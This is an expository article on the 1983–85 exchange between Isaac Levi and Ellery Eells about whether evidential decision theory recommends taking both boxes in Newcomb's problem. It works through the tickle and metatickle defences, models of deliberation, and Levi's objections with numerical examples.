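# Levi's "The Wrong Box" and Eells's reply: can evidential decision theory take both boxes in Newcomb's problem?

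## Newcomb's problem and the papers in the dispute

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure what their choices will bring. Two rules of choice that both look sound give opposite answers, and philosophers have argued since 1969 about which rule to keep. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Ellery Eells tried to show that one of them, evidential decision theory, does not give the answer most philosophers thought it gave. Isaac Levi attacked that attempt in *The Wrong Box* (1983). Eells replied in 1985, and Levi answered him in a three-page note. The exchange is short and fairly technical, but philosophers kept debating the question behind it, which is whether a person who is still deciding what to do can also say how likely they are to do it.

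### The two boxes

The puzzle came from William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratories in California. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's and published it in an essay (Nozick 1969). Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit that essay with introducing the puzzle to philosophers.

A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (act A1, or one-boxing) or take both (act A2, or two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast which they would do. If it forecast one-boxing (state S1), it put the million in the opaque box; if it forecast two-boxing (state S2), it left that box empty. The person knows all of this except which forecast the predictor made.

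In Nozick's telling, the predictor has often forecast this person's choices and has never, so far as they know, got one wrong. It has also been right about many other people facing these same boxes. The person is almost certain that the forecast is correct, but Nozick does not make the predictor infallible.

| | S1: predictor forecast one-boxing | S2: predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
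| A1: take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A2: take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the lower figure is $1,000 larger than the upper one, and the dominance argument for taking both boxes is based on this difference. As Eells states the dominance principle, an agent should do A if three conditions hold: the agent must do either A or B; which of them the agent does has no causal effect on which of two states obtains; and in either state the agent is better off having done A. All three seem to hold in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has already acted, and nothing the person does now can put a million dollars into the box or take it out.

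The condition about causes is essential. Suppose a student decides to go out instead of revising because, pass or fail, going out is more fun. This reasoning is bad because revising affects whether the student passes. In Newcomb's problem, the choice does not affect whether the million is there, so the two-boxer's reasoning avoids that fault. David Lewis, a two-boxer, wrote in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the million either already awaits the chooser or does not, and that the chooser cannot choose between taking it and leaving it.

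Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019) defends two-boxing without relying on dominance. It calls a causal dominance principle the crucial premise of the standard argument, but rejects the principle because of counterexamples. In the early 1980s, though, dominance was the argument that any defender of the evidential rule had to answer.

### Two ways to calculate expected utility

The case for one box starts from expected utility. To rate an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds the products. Eells illustrates this with an example adapted from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the book that gave evidential decision theory its standard form. A dinner guest must bring one bottle of wine, red or white, and has forgotten whether the hosts are serving chicken or beef. White with chicken and red with beef are each worth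 10 to the guest, red with chicken is worth 0, and white with beef is worth −10.

Suppose the probability of chicken is 0.6 whichever bottle the guest brings. White scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2, and red scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the guest should bring red. Now suppose the hosts tend to cook to suit the wine, so that the probability of chicken is 0.9 if the guest brings white and 0.3 if red. White scores 8 and red scores 7, so the guest should bring white, and would choose wrongly by ignoring the link between wine and menu.

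So the probabilities in the sum have to reflect the act. The two theories differ over how. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state conditional on the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here u(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S is the true state, and the sum runs over all the states. On the usual definition, P(S | A) is P(S & A) divided by P(A). P(A) is the probability that the agent, while deciding whether to do A, assigns to doing it. Much of the later argument is about whether the agent may have such an act probability.

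Causal decision theory gives no weight to what an act merely indicates. A simple version of its formula weights each result by the plain probability of the state:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

This version works only when the act cannot affect the states. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the theory's founders, used a more general form, which weights each result by the probability that it *would* come about if the agent *were* to do A. In the dinner example, the hosts respond to the wine, so the probability that they would serve chicken if the guest brought white is 0.9, the same as the conditional probability. The two theories differ only when an act is evidence for a state without causing it.

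Newcomb's problem is built to have that feature. Let utility equal dollars, and let the predictor be right 90% of the time whichever act the agent chooses, so that P(S1 | A1) and P(S2 | A2) are both 0.9. The evidential sums are:

V(A1) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(A2) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing wins by $799,000. The result does not depend on an uncanny predictor, either. With these payoffs the two sums are equal when the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, and anything better than that favours one box. (The 90% is the probability of a forecast given an act. The probability of an act given a forecast is a different quantity, and the two need not be equal.)

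For the causal sums, let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box:

U(A1) = $1,000,000 × p

U(A2) = $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

The expected value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing whatever p is, because a higher probability that the million is there raises both values equally. The predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

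Let a be P(S1 | A1) and b be P(S1 | A2). Then V(A1) is $1,000,000 × a, and V(A2) is $1,000,000 × b + $1,000, so the evidential rule favours taking both boxes exactly when a − b is less than 0.001. In the example above, a − b is 0.8. Anyone who wants to keep the evidential rule and still take both boxes therefore has to explain why, for a rational agent at the moment of choice, the act provides almost no evidence about the forecast. If it provides none, a and b both equal p, and the two formulas give the same values.

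### Where Eells and Levi stood

Most philosophers choose an act in Newcomb's problem together with a decision rule that recommends it. According to Lewis, one-boxers think it rational to maximise V and take their decision theory from Jeffrey, while two-boxers like himself think the chooser can't affect what is in the box. Lewis took his title from the one-boxers' taunt: if two-boxers are so rational, why do they go home with $1,000 while one-boxers go home with a million? He answered that the set-up rewards people for predicted irrationality, as two-boxers understand rationality, so ending up richer doesn't show who chose well.

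Eells held that the correct act is to take both boxes, but he also accepted the evidential rule that one-boxers use, a combination he knew was unusual. Several other two-boxers had concluded that the rule should be rejected, and he says plainly that he disagrees with them. Jeffrey and Huw Price also tried to reconcile the rule with two-boxing, but Eells devoted a book to the attempt.

An evidential theorist could accept one-boxing in Newcomb's problem itself, where intuitions differ. It is much harder to accept the counterpart of one-boxing in the more ordinary examples that philosophers had modelled on the problem. These involve what Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, calls a symptomatic act, which is evidence for a state it has no tendency to cause. Eells concedes that almost everyone thinks the counterpart of two-boxing is right in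 such cases. If the evidential rule favours the other act there, the rule looks false, whatever one thinks about Newcomb's problem itself.

Eells also wanted to protect a larger theory. He was a Bayesian who took probabilities to be a person's rational degrees of belief, and he connected them to choice through representation theorems. These theorems state that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then there is a probability function and a utility function such that the person prefers one thing to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. On this view probabilities explain preferences, so a failure of the expected utility rule would damage an account of belief as well as a piece of practical advice. Causal decision theorists proposed to repair the rule by adding causal notions to it. Eells thought that a successful defence without causal notions would have important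 advantages, and he set out to show that the evidential rule already gives the same prescriptions as dominance and causal decision theory. His argument, the tickle defence, is that agents who know their own beliefs and desires already have whatever evidence their act would supply.

Levi (1930–2018) taught at Columbia University. *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, by Seidenfeld, places him in the tradition of American pragmatism and finds decision theory embedded in his approach to every large philosophical problem. He rejected both causal decision theory and Eells's repair of its rival, evidential decision theory. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues that Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory, insofar as they conflict, are both suspect for the same reason, which is that someone deliberating about what to do should not assign probabilities to the options. He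 kept a form of expected utility that uses the probabilities of consequences given each act but not probabilities of the acts themselves.

That statement comes 24 years after *The Wrong Box*, and it would be a mistake to read all of it back into the earlier paper. Levi thanks Seidenfeld and Wolfgang Spohn for pushing him to conclude that such probabilities ought to be disallowed, and he dates his published argument for this to 1997. His refusal to join either camp is a better guide to the 1983 paper than his finished doctrine.

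### The papers in order

Levi had been writing about the problem for eight years before he published *The Wrong Box*. His *Newcomb's Many Problems* appeared in *Theory and Decision* in 1975, and a collection edited by Hooker, Leach and McClennen reprinted it in 1978. Eells finished his Berkeley doctoral dissertation on Newcomb's paradox in 1980 and published his book in 1982. Levi's *A Note on Newcombmania* came out in the *Journal of Philosophy* that same year.

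The rest of the exchange took place in that journal. Issue 9 of 1983 had two consecutive pieces on Levi's disputes with other decision theorists. In the first, *Levi against U-Maximization*, Lewis (1983), a leading causal theorist, defended causal decision theory against him. According to Lewis's own abstract, in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, Levi had claimed that Gibbard and Harper's version of the theory yields contradictory recommendations unless its defenders add further principles. Lewis replied that it needs only a ban on equivocation and a stipulation that Gibbard and Harper had already made, that outcomes be completely specific about whatever the agent cares about. In *The Wrong Box*, which begins on the page where Lewis's note ends, Levi criticised a defender of the evidential rule.

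Eells published two long papers in *Theory and Decision* in 1984. *Newcomb's Many Solutions* plays on the title of Levi's 1975 paper. *Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation* concerns metatickles, Eells's term for the evidence that agents get from observing their own deliberation. His direct reply to Levi, *Levi's "The Wrong Box"*, followed in 1985. Philosophie.ch's bibliography of his work, *Ellery Eells*, lists the reply in the second issue of volume 82, on pages 91 to 104. Levi's answer, *Epicycles*, starts on page 104.

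| Year | Work | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Levi, *Newcomb's Many Problems* | *Theory and Decision* 6, pp. 161–175 |
| 1982 | Eells, *Rational Decision and Causality* | Cambridge University Press |
| 1982 | Levi, *A Note on Newcombmania* | *Journal of Philosophy* 79(6), pp. 337–342 |
| 1983 | Levi, *The Wrong Box* | *Journal of Philosophy* 80(9), pp. 534–542 |
| 1985 | Eells, *Levi's "The Wrong Box"* | *Journal of Philosophy* 82(2), pp. 91–104 |
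| 1985 | Levi, *Epicycles* | *Journal of Philosophy* 82(2), pp. 104–106 |

Later bibliographies are not always reliable on these papers. Maher lists *The Wrong Box* under volume 50 of the *Journal of Philosophy*, a misprint for volume 80. Philosophie.ch's *Isaac Levi*, a long list of Levi's publications, omits both *The Wrong Box* and *Epicycles*.

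## Eells's case that evidential decision theory takes both boxes

In *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells works out the causal structure of the more ordinary counterexamples to the evidential rule in chapter 4, defends the rule against them in chapters 6 and 7, and takes up Newcomb's problem last, in chapter 8. The argument is easiest to follow in that order.

### The smoking gene

Suppose someone who enjoys smoking wrongly believes that it doesn't cause lung cancer. They think a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, so smokers get cancer more often than other people, but giving up would protect nobody. On this view, they are better off smoking whether or not they have the gene, and deciding not to smoke can't change their genes. But smoking is evidence of the gene, so if they care much more about avoiding cancer than about cigarettes, abstaining seems to be the right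 choice under the evidential rule.

Eells's answer starts from how the gene could lead a rational person to smoke. The gene affects their choice only by giving them a desire to smoke, and they smoke because smoking looks best given what they want and believe. So a person who knows how much they want a cigarette already has any evidence of the gene that smoking would give them. Among people who want one equally badly, those who smoke are no more likely to have the gene than those who don't.

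Eells's general assumption is that a common cause makes a rational person perform an act by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act best on a rational evaluation (quoted from the book in Huttegger, 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). Eells also assumes that the agent believes this, which matters because the probabilities in the rule are the agent's own.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets the reasoning out in probabilities. Let C be the common cause, A the act, S the state, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. The cause affects the act only through T, so once T is fixed the cause makes no difference:

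P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

The agent knows T, so P(T) = 1 and T drops out:

P(A | C) = P(A | not-C)

Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so the act tells the agent nothing about the cause:

P(C | A) = P(C | not-A)

To extend the argument from the gene to the cancer, Eells also had to assume that a common cause screens off its effects from each other. So among people with the gene, smokers and abstainers get cancer equally often, and the same holds among people without it. Then P(S | A) = P(S | not-A). The evidential and causal formulas therefore contain the same probabilities, and smoking, the dominant act, has the higher expected utility under both.

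Some common causes don't behave this way. When two billiard balls collide, the collision causes both of their later paths, but someone who knows about the collision can still learn where one ball went from where the other did. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) defended the evidential rule without the extra assumption, relying on claims about rational deliberation instead of causality. Their defense requires that the agent's knowledge of their own reasons screen off the choice from the state, and that the agent believe any slip between choosing and acting is random with respect to the outcome.

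A gene might also change how a person reasons without changing their desires. Khan quotes Eells's answer that the agent believes any such influence is negligible compared with whatever made them rational, such as their training. Most people may well believe this, but it is still an assumption about the agent's beliefs, and a rational person could doubt that the influence is negligible.

### The argument applied to the boxes

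In Newcomb's problem, the common cause is whatever feature of the agent's mind lets the predictor forecast the choice. The tickle defence gets its name from a version in which the agent feels a tickle in the left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. An agent who knows whether they feel the tickle learns nothing more from their choice about whether the million is there.

The argument also works with an imperfect sign. Let T be an inclination to one-box, and suppose the agent starts with P(S1) = 0.5, P(T | S1) = 0.9 and P(T | S2) = 0.1. People with the inclination take one box 80% of the time and people without it 20% of the time, and the act and the forecast are connected only through T.

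An agent who doesn't yet know whether they have T treats the act as evidence of it. T is 80% likely given one-boxing and 20% likely given two-boxing. The probability of the million is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 given one-boxing, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 given two-boxing.

| What the agent knows | Probability of the million if A1 | Probability of the million if A2 | V(A1) | V(A2) |
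|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet about T | 0.74 | 0.26 | $740,000 | $261,000 |
| They have T | 0.9 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| They lack T | 0.1 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Once the agent knows about T, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whichever way the inclination goes. (The predictor has to be fallible here, because an inclination that leaves the act open can't screen it off from a forecast that always matches it. Levi took up that case.)

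However, the agent has to be almost certain of T. At 99% confidence in T, the act still provides enough evidence to put one-boxing about $28,000 ahead. With these numbers, the evidential rule favors taking both boxes only when the agent is roughly 99.97% sure of T.

### Metatickles

Most people in front of the boxes would feel no tickle, and many couldn't say which way they were inclined. Eells thought deliberation itself would supply the missing evidence. As Sobel (1986) describes the process in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, the agent calculates the expected utilities, leans towards an act, treats the leaning as information, then recalculates and adjusts until the probabilities and inclinations stop changing. Eells held that by then the agent's acts would be independent of every state they believed they could not affect.

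In the worked example, the first calculation puts one-boxing far ahead, and the agent leans towards one box. That leaning is evidence of T. If it makes the agent certain of T, the second calculation favours two boxes by $1,000, and the agent starts to lean the other way. But the new leaning is evidence too. An agent who notices it may begin to doubt T, and a small doubt is enough to put one-boxing back in front. So Eells had to show that the process settles down, and that it settles on two boxes. (He also took it for granted that agents can assign probabilities to their own acts, which Levi came to deny.)

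Seidenfeld objected to the recalculating step in his comments at the Philosophy of Science Association's 1984 meeting. Bayesian agents learn by updating their probabilities on new evidence. The result of a calculation follows by arithmetic from probabilities and utilities that the agent already has, and standard Bayesian theory treats agents as certain of all mathematical truths from the start. Calculating that one-boxing scores $740,000 therefore gives them no new evidence.

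One reply is to relax the standard theory to allow for people who learn by working things out. In *Causal Decision Theory*, his paper for the same meeting, Eells (1985) cites work by Ian Hacking and Daniel Garber, who had both tried to do this. People obviously do learn from calculation, but the defence then needs an odd sort of agent, one who knows their own desires perfectly and can still learn something unexpected from their own arithmetic.

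Eells could also return to the simpler 1982 argument, in which the agent knows T and recalculates nothing. For that agent, the act is never evidence about the forecast, so the two rules never disagree. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) objects that this solves the problem only by dismissing it.

Lewis had made a similar point in 1981. He granted that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people whose choices depend partly on something other than their beliefs and desires, or who can't tell how strong their desires are until they act. Eells was somewhat sympathetic to this, and Sobel quotes him as saying that a decision theory should preferably apply to less sophisticated agents.

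Huttegger replies that causal decision theory also idealises, since it expects agents to weigh every relevant causal relationship, and that it is fair to compare the best versions of the two theories. This answers the charge of being unrealistic, but it doesn't help someone who is 99% sure of T. Under the evidential rule they should still take one box, while under the causal rule they should take both, and applying the causal rule requires no self-knowledge.

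### Slips between choice and act

Even someone with perfect self-knowledge knows only what they choose, and people sometimes choose one thing and do another. Bas van Fraassen raised this as a problem for Jeffrey, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners must each confess or keep quiet. Confessing corresponds to taking both boxes, because it gets each prisoner a shorter sentence whatever the other does. But they serve four years each if both confess and only one year each if neither does. Each thinks the other reasons in much the same way, so each prisoner's choice is evidence of the other's without causing it.

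Suppose Eells is right that self-knowledge screens off one prisoner's choice from the other's. Van Fraassen added that either prisoner might slip, and that whatever makes one slip tends to make the other slip in the same direction. A prisoner who has decided to confess, and knows exactly why, would still take their own silence as a sign that the other had kept silent too. Silence is then evidence of a one-year sentence and confession of a four-year sentence, so the evidential rule favours silence. A predictor who foresaw slips as well as decisions would create the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem.

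Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, works out a condition he calls symmetric fallibility, which would rule out such cases. It requires that, given the agent's beliefs and desires and what the other prisoner does, deciding on silence and then confessing is exactly as probable as deciding to confess and then staying silent. Van Fraassen's prisoners violate this condition because, when the other prisoner confesses, deciding on silence and then confessing is more likely than the reverse.

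Eells and Sober defended a condition of this kind by appealing to the purpose of decision theory. They argued that if an agent thinks their act will match the other prisoner's whatever they decide, deciding has little point, and bad advice in such a case does not count against a theory. They added that the evidential rule goes wrong only to the extent that the situation is like this.

Armendt accepts the extreme case but rejects the extension. Even if slips slightly favor one option, the decision can still be almost entirely effective, and advice on what to decide is then appropriate. He also imagines an agent who believes that space aliens undetectably influence their choices in a random 1% of problems. That agent can't be sure that any particular choice depends only on their own beliefs and desires, but it would be absurd to tell them that decision theory is useless to them in the other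 99%.

Sobel points out that van Fraassen's example of the prisoners is far-fetched. A stroke might stop someone from carrying out a decision to confess, but nobody expects strokes to hit either both prisoners or neither. The example still counts against Eells's general claim that the evidential rule gives the right answer for every rational agent, because a rational agent could believe van Fraassen's story.

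### Where deliberation ends

Brian Skyrms granted Eells's assumptions and asked where the process of leaning and recalculating would stop. In his model, as Huttegger presents it, the agent's probability of two-boxing rises while V(A2) is greater than V(A1) and falls while it is smaller. Two-boxing has the higher value only if the gap between P(S1 | A1) and P(S1 | A2) is under 0.001. If the gap stays larger than that, the agent moves toward taking one box. To capture Eells's idea, Skyrms let the gap shrink smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act, since a person who already knows what they will do learns little by doing it.

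This does not lead the agent to take both boxes. Let x be the probability of two-boxing and suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), which makes it 0.8 when the agent is undecided. One-boxing then looks better, so x falls, and the gap shrinks with it until it reaches 0.001 when x is about 0.0003. Below that point two-boxing looks better and x rises again, so the agent gets stuck there, almost sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who starts out more than about 99.97% sure of two-boxing ends up certain of it.

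In 1984 Eells answered with a different model, in which agents also feel some urgency to act and so avoid getting stuck in indecision. Huttegger objects that how much a person hurries or procrastinates is not part of their preferences between outcomes, so Eells had in effect invented a new decision theory when he meant to defend the old one. Huttegger also finds it unclear why urgency should push an undecided agent towards two boxes rather than one.

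Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule about which way the agent leans but changes the assumption about the gap between the two conditional probabilities. In his model the gap shrinks as deliberation goes on, however sure or unsure the agent is about the act. The agent may lean towards one box for a while, but eventually the gap drops below the threshold, two-boxing has the higher expected utility, and the agent becomes certain of taking both boxes. Skyrms's agent stops deliberating when the two acts tie. Huttegger asks why a rational person would stop there, when the act still seems to carry evidence that more thought might uncover.

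That is a good question to put to Skyrms, but the model assumes much of what Eells needed to prove, that deliberation makes the evidence disappear. Huttegger accepts that it won't always. Deliberation can cycle without settling, and agents may believe that the predictor knows more about how they decide than they can learn by reflection. Huttegger's claim covers agents who act with "integrity", whose choice depends only on their probabilities, their utilities and a decision rule they endorse. An agent who suspects hidden influences may still take one box.

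The restriction matters a lot in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's record is so good that a reasonable person might well conclude it knows something about them that they don't.

### Problems where no act dominates

Two-boxing is better whatever the probability of the million, so it doesn't matter what that probability is when deliberation ends, as long as the act no longer affects it. In other problems, the final probability does matter. Sobel describes a cinema-goer who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the stall has sold out. They believe that a subliminal message flashes on the screen if and only if there is popcorn, and that they would go to the stall if and only if the message influenced them. Going would be a near-certain sign of popcorn, so going is the better choice by the evidential rule. The more they lean towards going, the more likely popcorn seems. Even if going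 eventually stops being evidence, by then they are nearly certain that there is popcorn, so they go to the stall although it has sold out.

Eells might answer that an inclination that comes from arithmetic is not evidence of a message on the screen. But Sobel notes that the example doesn't need the message, since a manager could reliably predict customers' choices and stock the stall accordingly. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, maintains that in some problems of this kind, even ideal agents who attend to their metatickles would choose differently under the two theories.

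Eells thought causal decision theory had a similar weakness. Armendt discusses an example from Eells and William Harper, in which a reliable predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose option Z.

| | Predictor forecast Z | Predictor forecast "not Z" |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

The causal rule picks X if the agent initially gives a forecast of Z a probability above a half, Z if that probability is between a third and a half, and Y if it is lower. Yet an agent who was sure of choosing X would expect the forecast "not Z" and wish to switch to Y, and one who was sure of choosing Z would wish to switch to X. Only an agent who was sure of choosing Y would not wish to switch. Eells took Y to be the right answer and concluded that causal theorists need metatickles too. Armendt thinks they don't, because the right act is the one that is best on the agent's probabilities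 at the time of choice, and agents can put anything they learn from deliberating into the causal formula like any other information.

Khan tests Huttegger's model on another unstable problem, Death in Damascus. Death has an appointment with Tereza tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo, and reliably predicts where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 to her, dying 0, and the journey costs 1. The evidential values are:

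V(stay) = 10 × P(Death in Aleppo | stay)

V(flee) = 9 − 10 × P(Death in Aleppo | flee)

These values are equal when the two conditional probabilities add up to 0.9. In Newcomb's problem, the values are equal when the two conditional probabilities differ by 0.001. Bringing the probabilities together shrinks their difference, so deliberation that does this always leads the Newcomb agent to take both boxes, and Khan confirms that the details of the process don't affect this result. But deliberation need not change the sum of the probabilities. If they move towards each other at the same rate, their sum stays the same, and Tereza's starting point determines what she does. If Death is 99% reliable either way, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99. Their sum is 1, which is above 0.9, so she becomes certain of staying.

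Causal theorists who let Tereza deliberate, as James Joyce does, conclude that she ends up undecided, with a probability of fleeing slightly below one half. Khan finds that the evidential agent would match this result only if her probabilities took a less direct route and met at exactly the right moment, which looks forced. Eells had claimed that his rule agrees with causal decision theory in general. On Huttegger's model, the two agree in Newcomb's problem, but they agree in Death in Damascus only under special assumptions.

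## Levi's objections in "The Wrong Box" and Eells's answer

Eells starts with an agent who knows the probability of each forecast given each act, and then looks for self-knowledge that cancels the connection between act and forecast. Levi had doubted since 1975 that Newcomb's story supplies those probabilities. He also came to deny that deliberating agents should assign probabilities to their own acts, which Eells had relied on.

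Levi's 1983 article has no abstract, and PhilPapers, an index of work in philosophy, lists only seven works that cite it. With so little commentary, it is hard to reconstruct the exchange step by step. The arguments that one can safely credit to Levi or Eells come from related papers.

### What "99% accurate" leaves open

The evidential rule requires the probability of each forecast given each act. A chooser who knows only that the predictor gets 99% of its forecasts right overall can't work out these probabilities from that figure. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, attributes this point to Levi's 1975 paper, *Newcomb's Many Problems*. Levi took high accuracy to mean that the forecast is very probably correct overall, and argued that on this reading the problem has no determinate solution.

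Imagine 1,000 choosers and a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for all of them.

| | Forecast one-boxing | Forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0 | 10 |
| Take both boxes | 0 | 990 |

The predictor is right 990 times out of 1,000, but the opaque box is empty every time, so taking only that box is no evidence that it contains the million. Under the evidential rule, the expected payoff is $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. If the predictor were instead right about 99% of the one-boxers and 99% of the two-boxers, its overall accuracy would be the same, but the expected payoffs would be $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

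The overall record is an average over the two groups:

P(correct) = P(A1) × P(S1 | A1) + P(A2) × P(S2 | A2)

Deriving the conditional probabilities from the predictor's record requires knowing how common each act is. If half the choosers take one box, a 99% record makes P(S1 | A1) exceed P(S1 | A2) by 0.98, however the predictor's mistakes are distributed, and the rule clearly favours one box. With a 99% record, the rule can favour two boxes only if no more than about 1% of people choose the rarer act. Levi's point is therefore correct, but it changes the advice only when one of the acts is about as rare as the predictor's mistakes.

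Accuracy might also mean that people usually do what the predictor forecast. Let P(A1 | S1) and P(A2 | S2) both be 0.9, and let the predictor forecast one-boxing for only one person in 10,000. A million choosers would then divide like this:

| | Forecast one-boxing | Forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 90 | 99,990 |
| Take both boxes | 10 | 899,910 |

Of the 100,080 people who take one box, only 90 find the million. Bayes' theorem, which turns the probability of an act given a forecast into the probability of a forecast given an act, yields the same proportion:

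P(S1 | A1) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0009

One box is therefore worth about $899. Two boxes are worth about $1,011, because ten of the 899,920 two-boxers also find the million. The million is still about 80 times as likely for a one-boxer as for a two-boxer, but both chances are so small that the visible $1,000 outweighs the difference.

This result also depends on an extreme starting probability. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for one person in 100, taking one box is worth about $83,000 and taking two about $2,100. The rule switches to two boxes only when P(S1) or P(S2) falls below roughly one in 8,900.

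The story doesn't specify P(S1), though, and Levi thought a rational agent could have a set of permissible probability distributions instead of a single one. If the set includes both very low and middling values of P(S1), two-boxing has the higher expected utility on some distributions and one-boxing on others.

### Stipulating the missing probabilities

In the 1984 paper whose title plays on Levi's, Eells examined solutions to Newcomb's problem proposed by Levi, Terence Horgan and Henry Kyburg. He argued that Levi's and Horgan's were not genuine solutions and that Kyburg's was correct if suitably elaborated and modified.

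Neal argues that Levi's objection need not end the discussion, because the missing probabilities can be written into the problem. In Neal's version, the predictor has the same probability, R, of being right about people who take one box and people who take both. R therefore measures the predictor's skill, however many people choose each act. A predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everybody has no skill, since it could make the same forecasts without examining anyone.

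David Wolpert and Gregory Benford have also called Newcomb's problem incomplete. On one of their readings, the forecast and the choice are probabilistically independent. Neal objects that this reading discards the predictor's ability to foresee choices, the defining feature of Newcomb's problem.

Levi's observation remains true, because the stipulation adds information. Nozick's chooser is almost certain that the forecast is correct, but this doesn't determine how accurate the forecast is for each act. Once someone adds those probabilities, the two rules conflict again.

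The addition also creates a difficulty for Eells. R first describes what an outside observer would conclude from past forecasts, and Eells can accept that. In the earlier example of an inclination T, the forecast is right for 74% of one-boxers and 74% of two-boxers. But an agent who knows they have T thinks the forecast is 90% likely to be right if they take one box and only 10% likely if they take both.

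Neal excludes such agents by also requiring that nothing the participant knows while deliberating change the probability, given either act, that the forecast is correct. This covers private knowledge, including an initial inclination to take one box, which is the sort of evidence Eells called a metatickle.

Neal's condition is incompatible with screening off. Let B be everything the agent knows, and let p be the probability of S1 given B. If B screens off the act, the forecast is correct with probability p given one-boxing and 1 − p given two-boxing. Both can equal R, as the condition requires, only if R is 0.5, and then the predictor is no better than a coin toss. Eells therefore has to deny that a rational agent could satisfy Neal's condition when the predictor is skilled.

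José Luis Bermúdez has challenged defenders of Newcomb's problem to fully describe a case in which a rational person could have the required probabilities. Neal responds with scenarios that need only today's technology. The predictor might use a participant's age, school grades or birthplace, and would need only moderate accuracy. To resist these cases, Eells would have to make a strong claim about self-knowledge, namely that such facts are connected with the choice only through reasons the participant can identify. Neal agrees with Eells that the participant should take both boxes, but reaches that answer with the causal rule.

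### Act probabilities inside the tickle defence

Eells's proof reverses P(A | C) = P(A | not-C) to get P(C | A) = P(C | not-A). The starting equation contains probabilities for the agent's own act. Anyone who has both of them, and a probability for the cause, also has an act probability:

P(A) = P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not-C) × P(not-C)

An agent who isn't allowed to assign probabilities to acts therefore can't use Eells's starting equation. Levi accepts probabilities of states given acts, so the agent could adopt P(C | A) = P(C | not-A) directly. But the causal story about genes and desires was supposed to establish that equation, and an agent who can't derive it from the starting equation has to assume it separately. Levi returned to the smoking example in a 1985 essay, *Common Causes, Smoking, and Lung Cancer*.

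Act probabilities can also enter the causal theory if its user describes results too coarsely. Suppose the only results in Gibbard and Harper's formula are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", each with probability 0.5, and that people do what the predictor forecast 90% of the time. The value of a full box is then an average of $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, weighted by how likely the agent is to take one box or both when it is full. That comes to $1,000,100, and an empty box is worth $900, so both acts score $500,500. If the results are instead exact sums of money, two-boxing scores $1,000 more than one-boxing.

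Lewis's 1983 requirement that outcomes be completely specific rules out this kind of inconsistency and removes the act probabilities from the calculation. Eells had no equally simple way to remove them from his proof.

### A predictor that never errs

The tickle defence has most trouble with an infallible predictor, a case that Levi raised in 1975 and Seidenfeld later restated. Here P(S1 | A1) and P(S2 | A2) are both 1. If no one-boxer ever finds an empty box, then no one-boxer with a particular desire or inclination does either. So for any state of mind T that leaves both acts possible:

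P(S1 | A1 & T) = 1 and P(S1 | A2 & T) = 0

Knowing T makes no difference to the evidence. One box is worth $1,000,000 and two are worth $1,000, however well the agent knows themselves.

A similar difficulty arises even when the predictor is far from infallible. Among people with T, let x be the probability of one-boxing and p the probability that the predictor forecast it. If T screens off the act from the forecast, the forecast is correct with probability xp + (1 − x)(1 − p). This is a weighted average of x and 1 − x, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. The predictor can therefore do no better than someone who knew T and bet on the more likely act.

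A predictor can be right 99% of the time, then, only if people's states of mind make their acts at least 99% predictable on average. Eells's agents know their own states of mind, so before they finish choosing, they must be able to forecast their choices, on average, at least as well as the predictor does.

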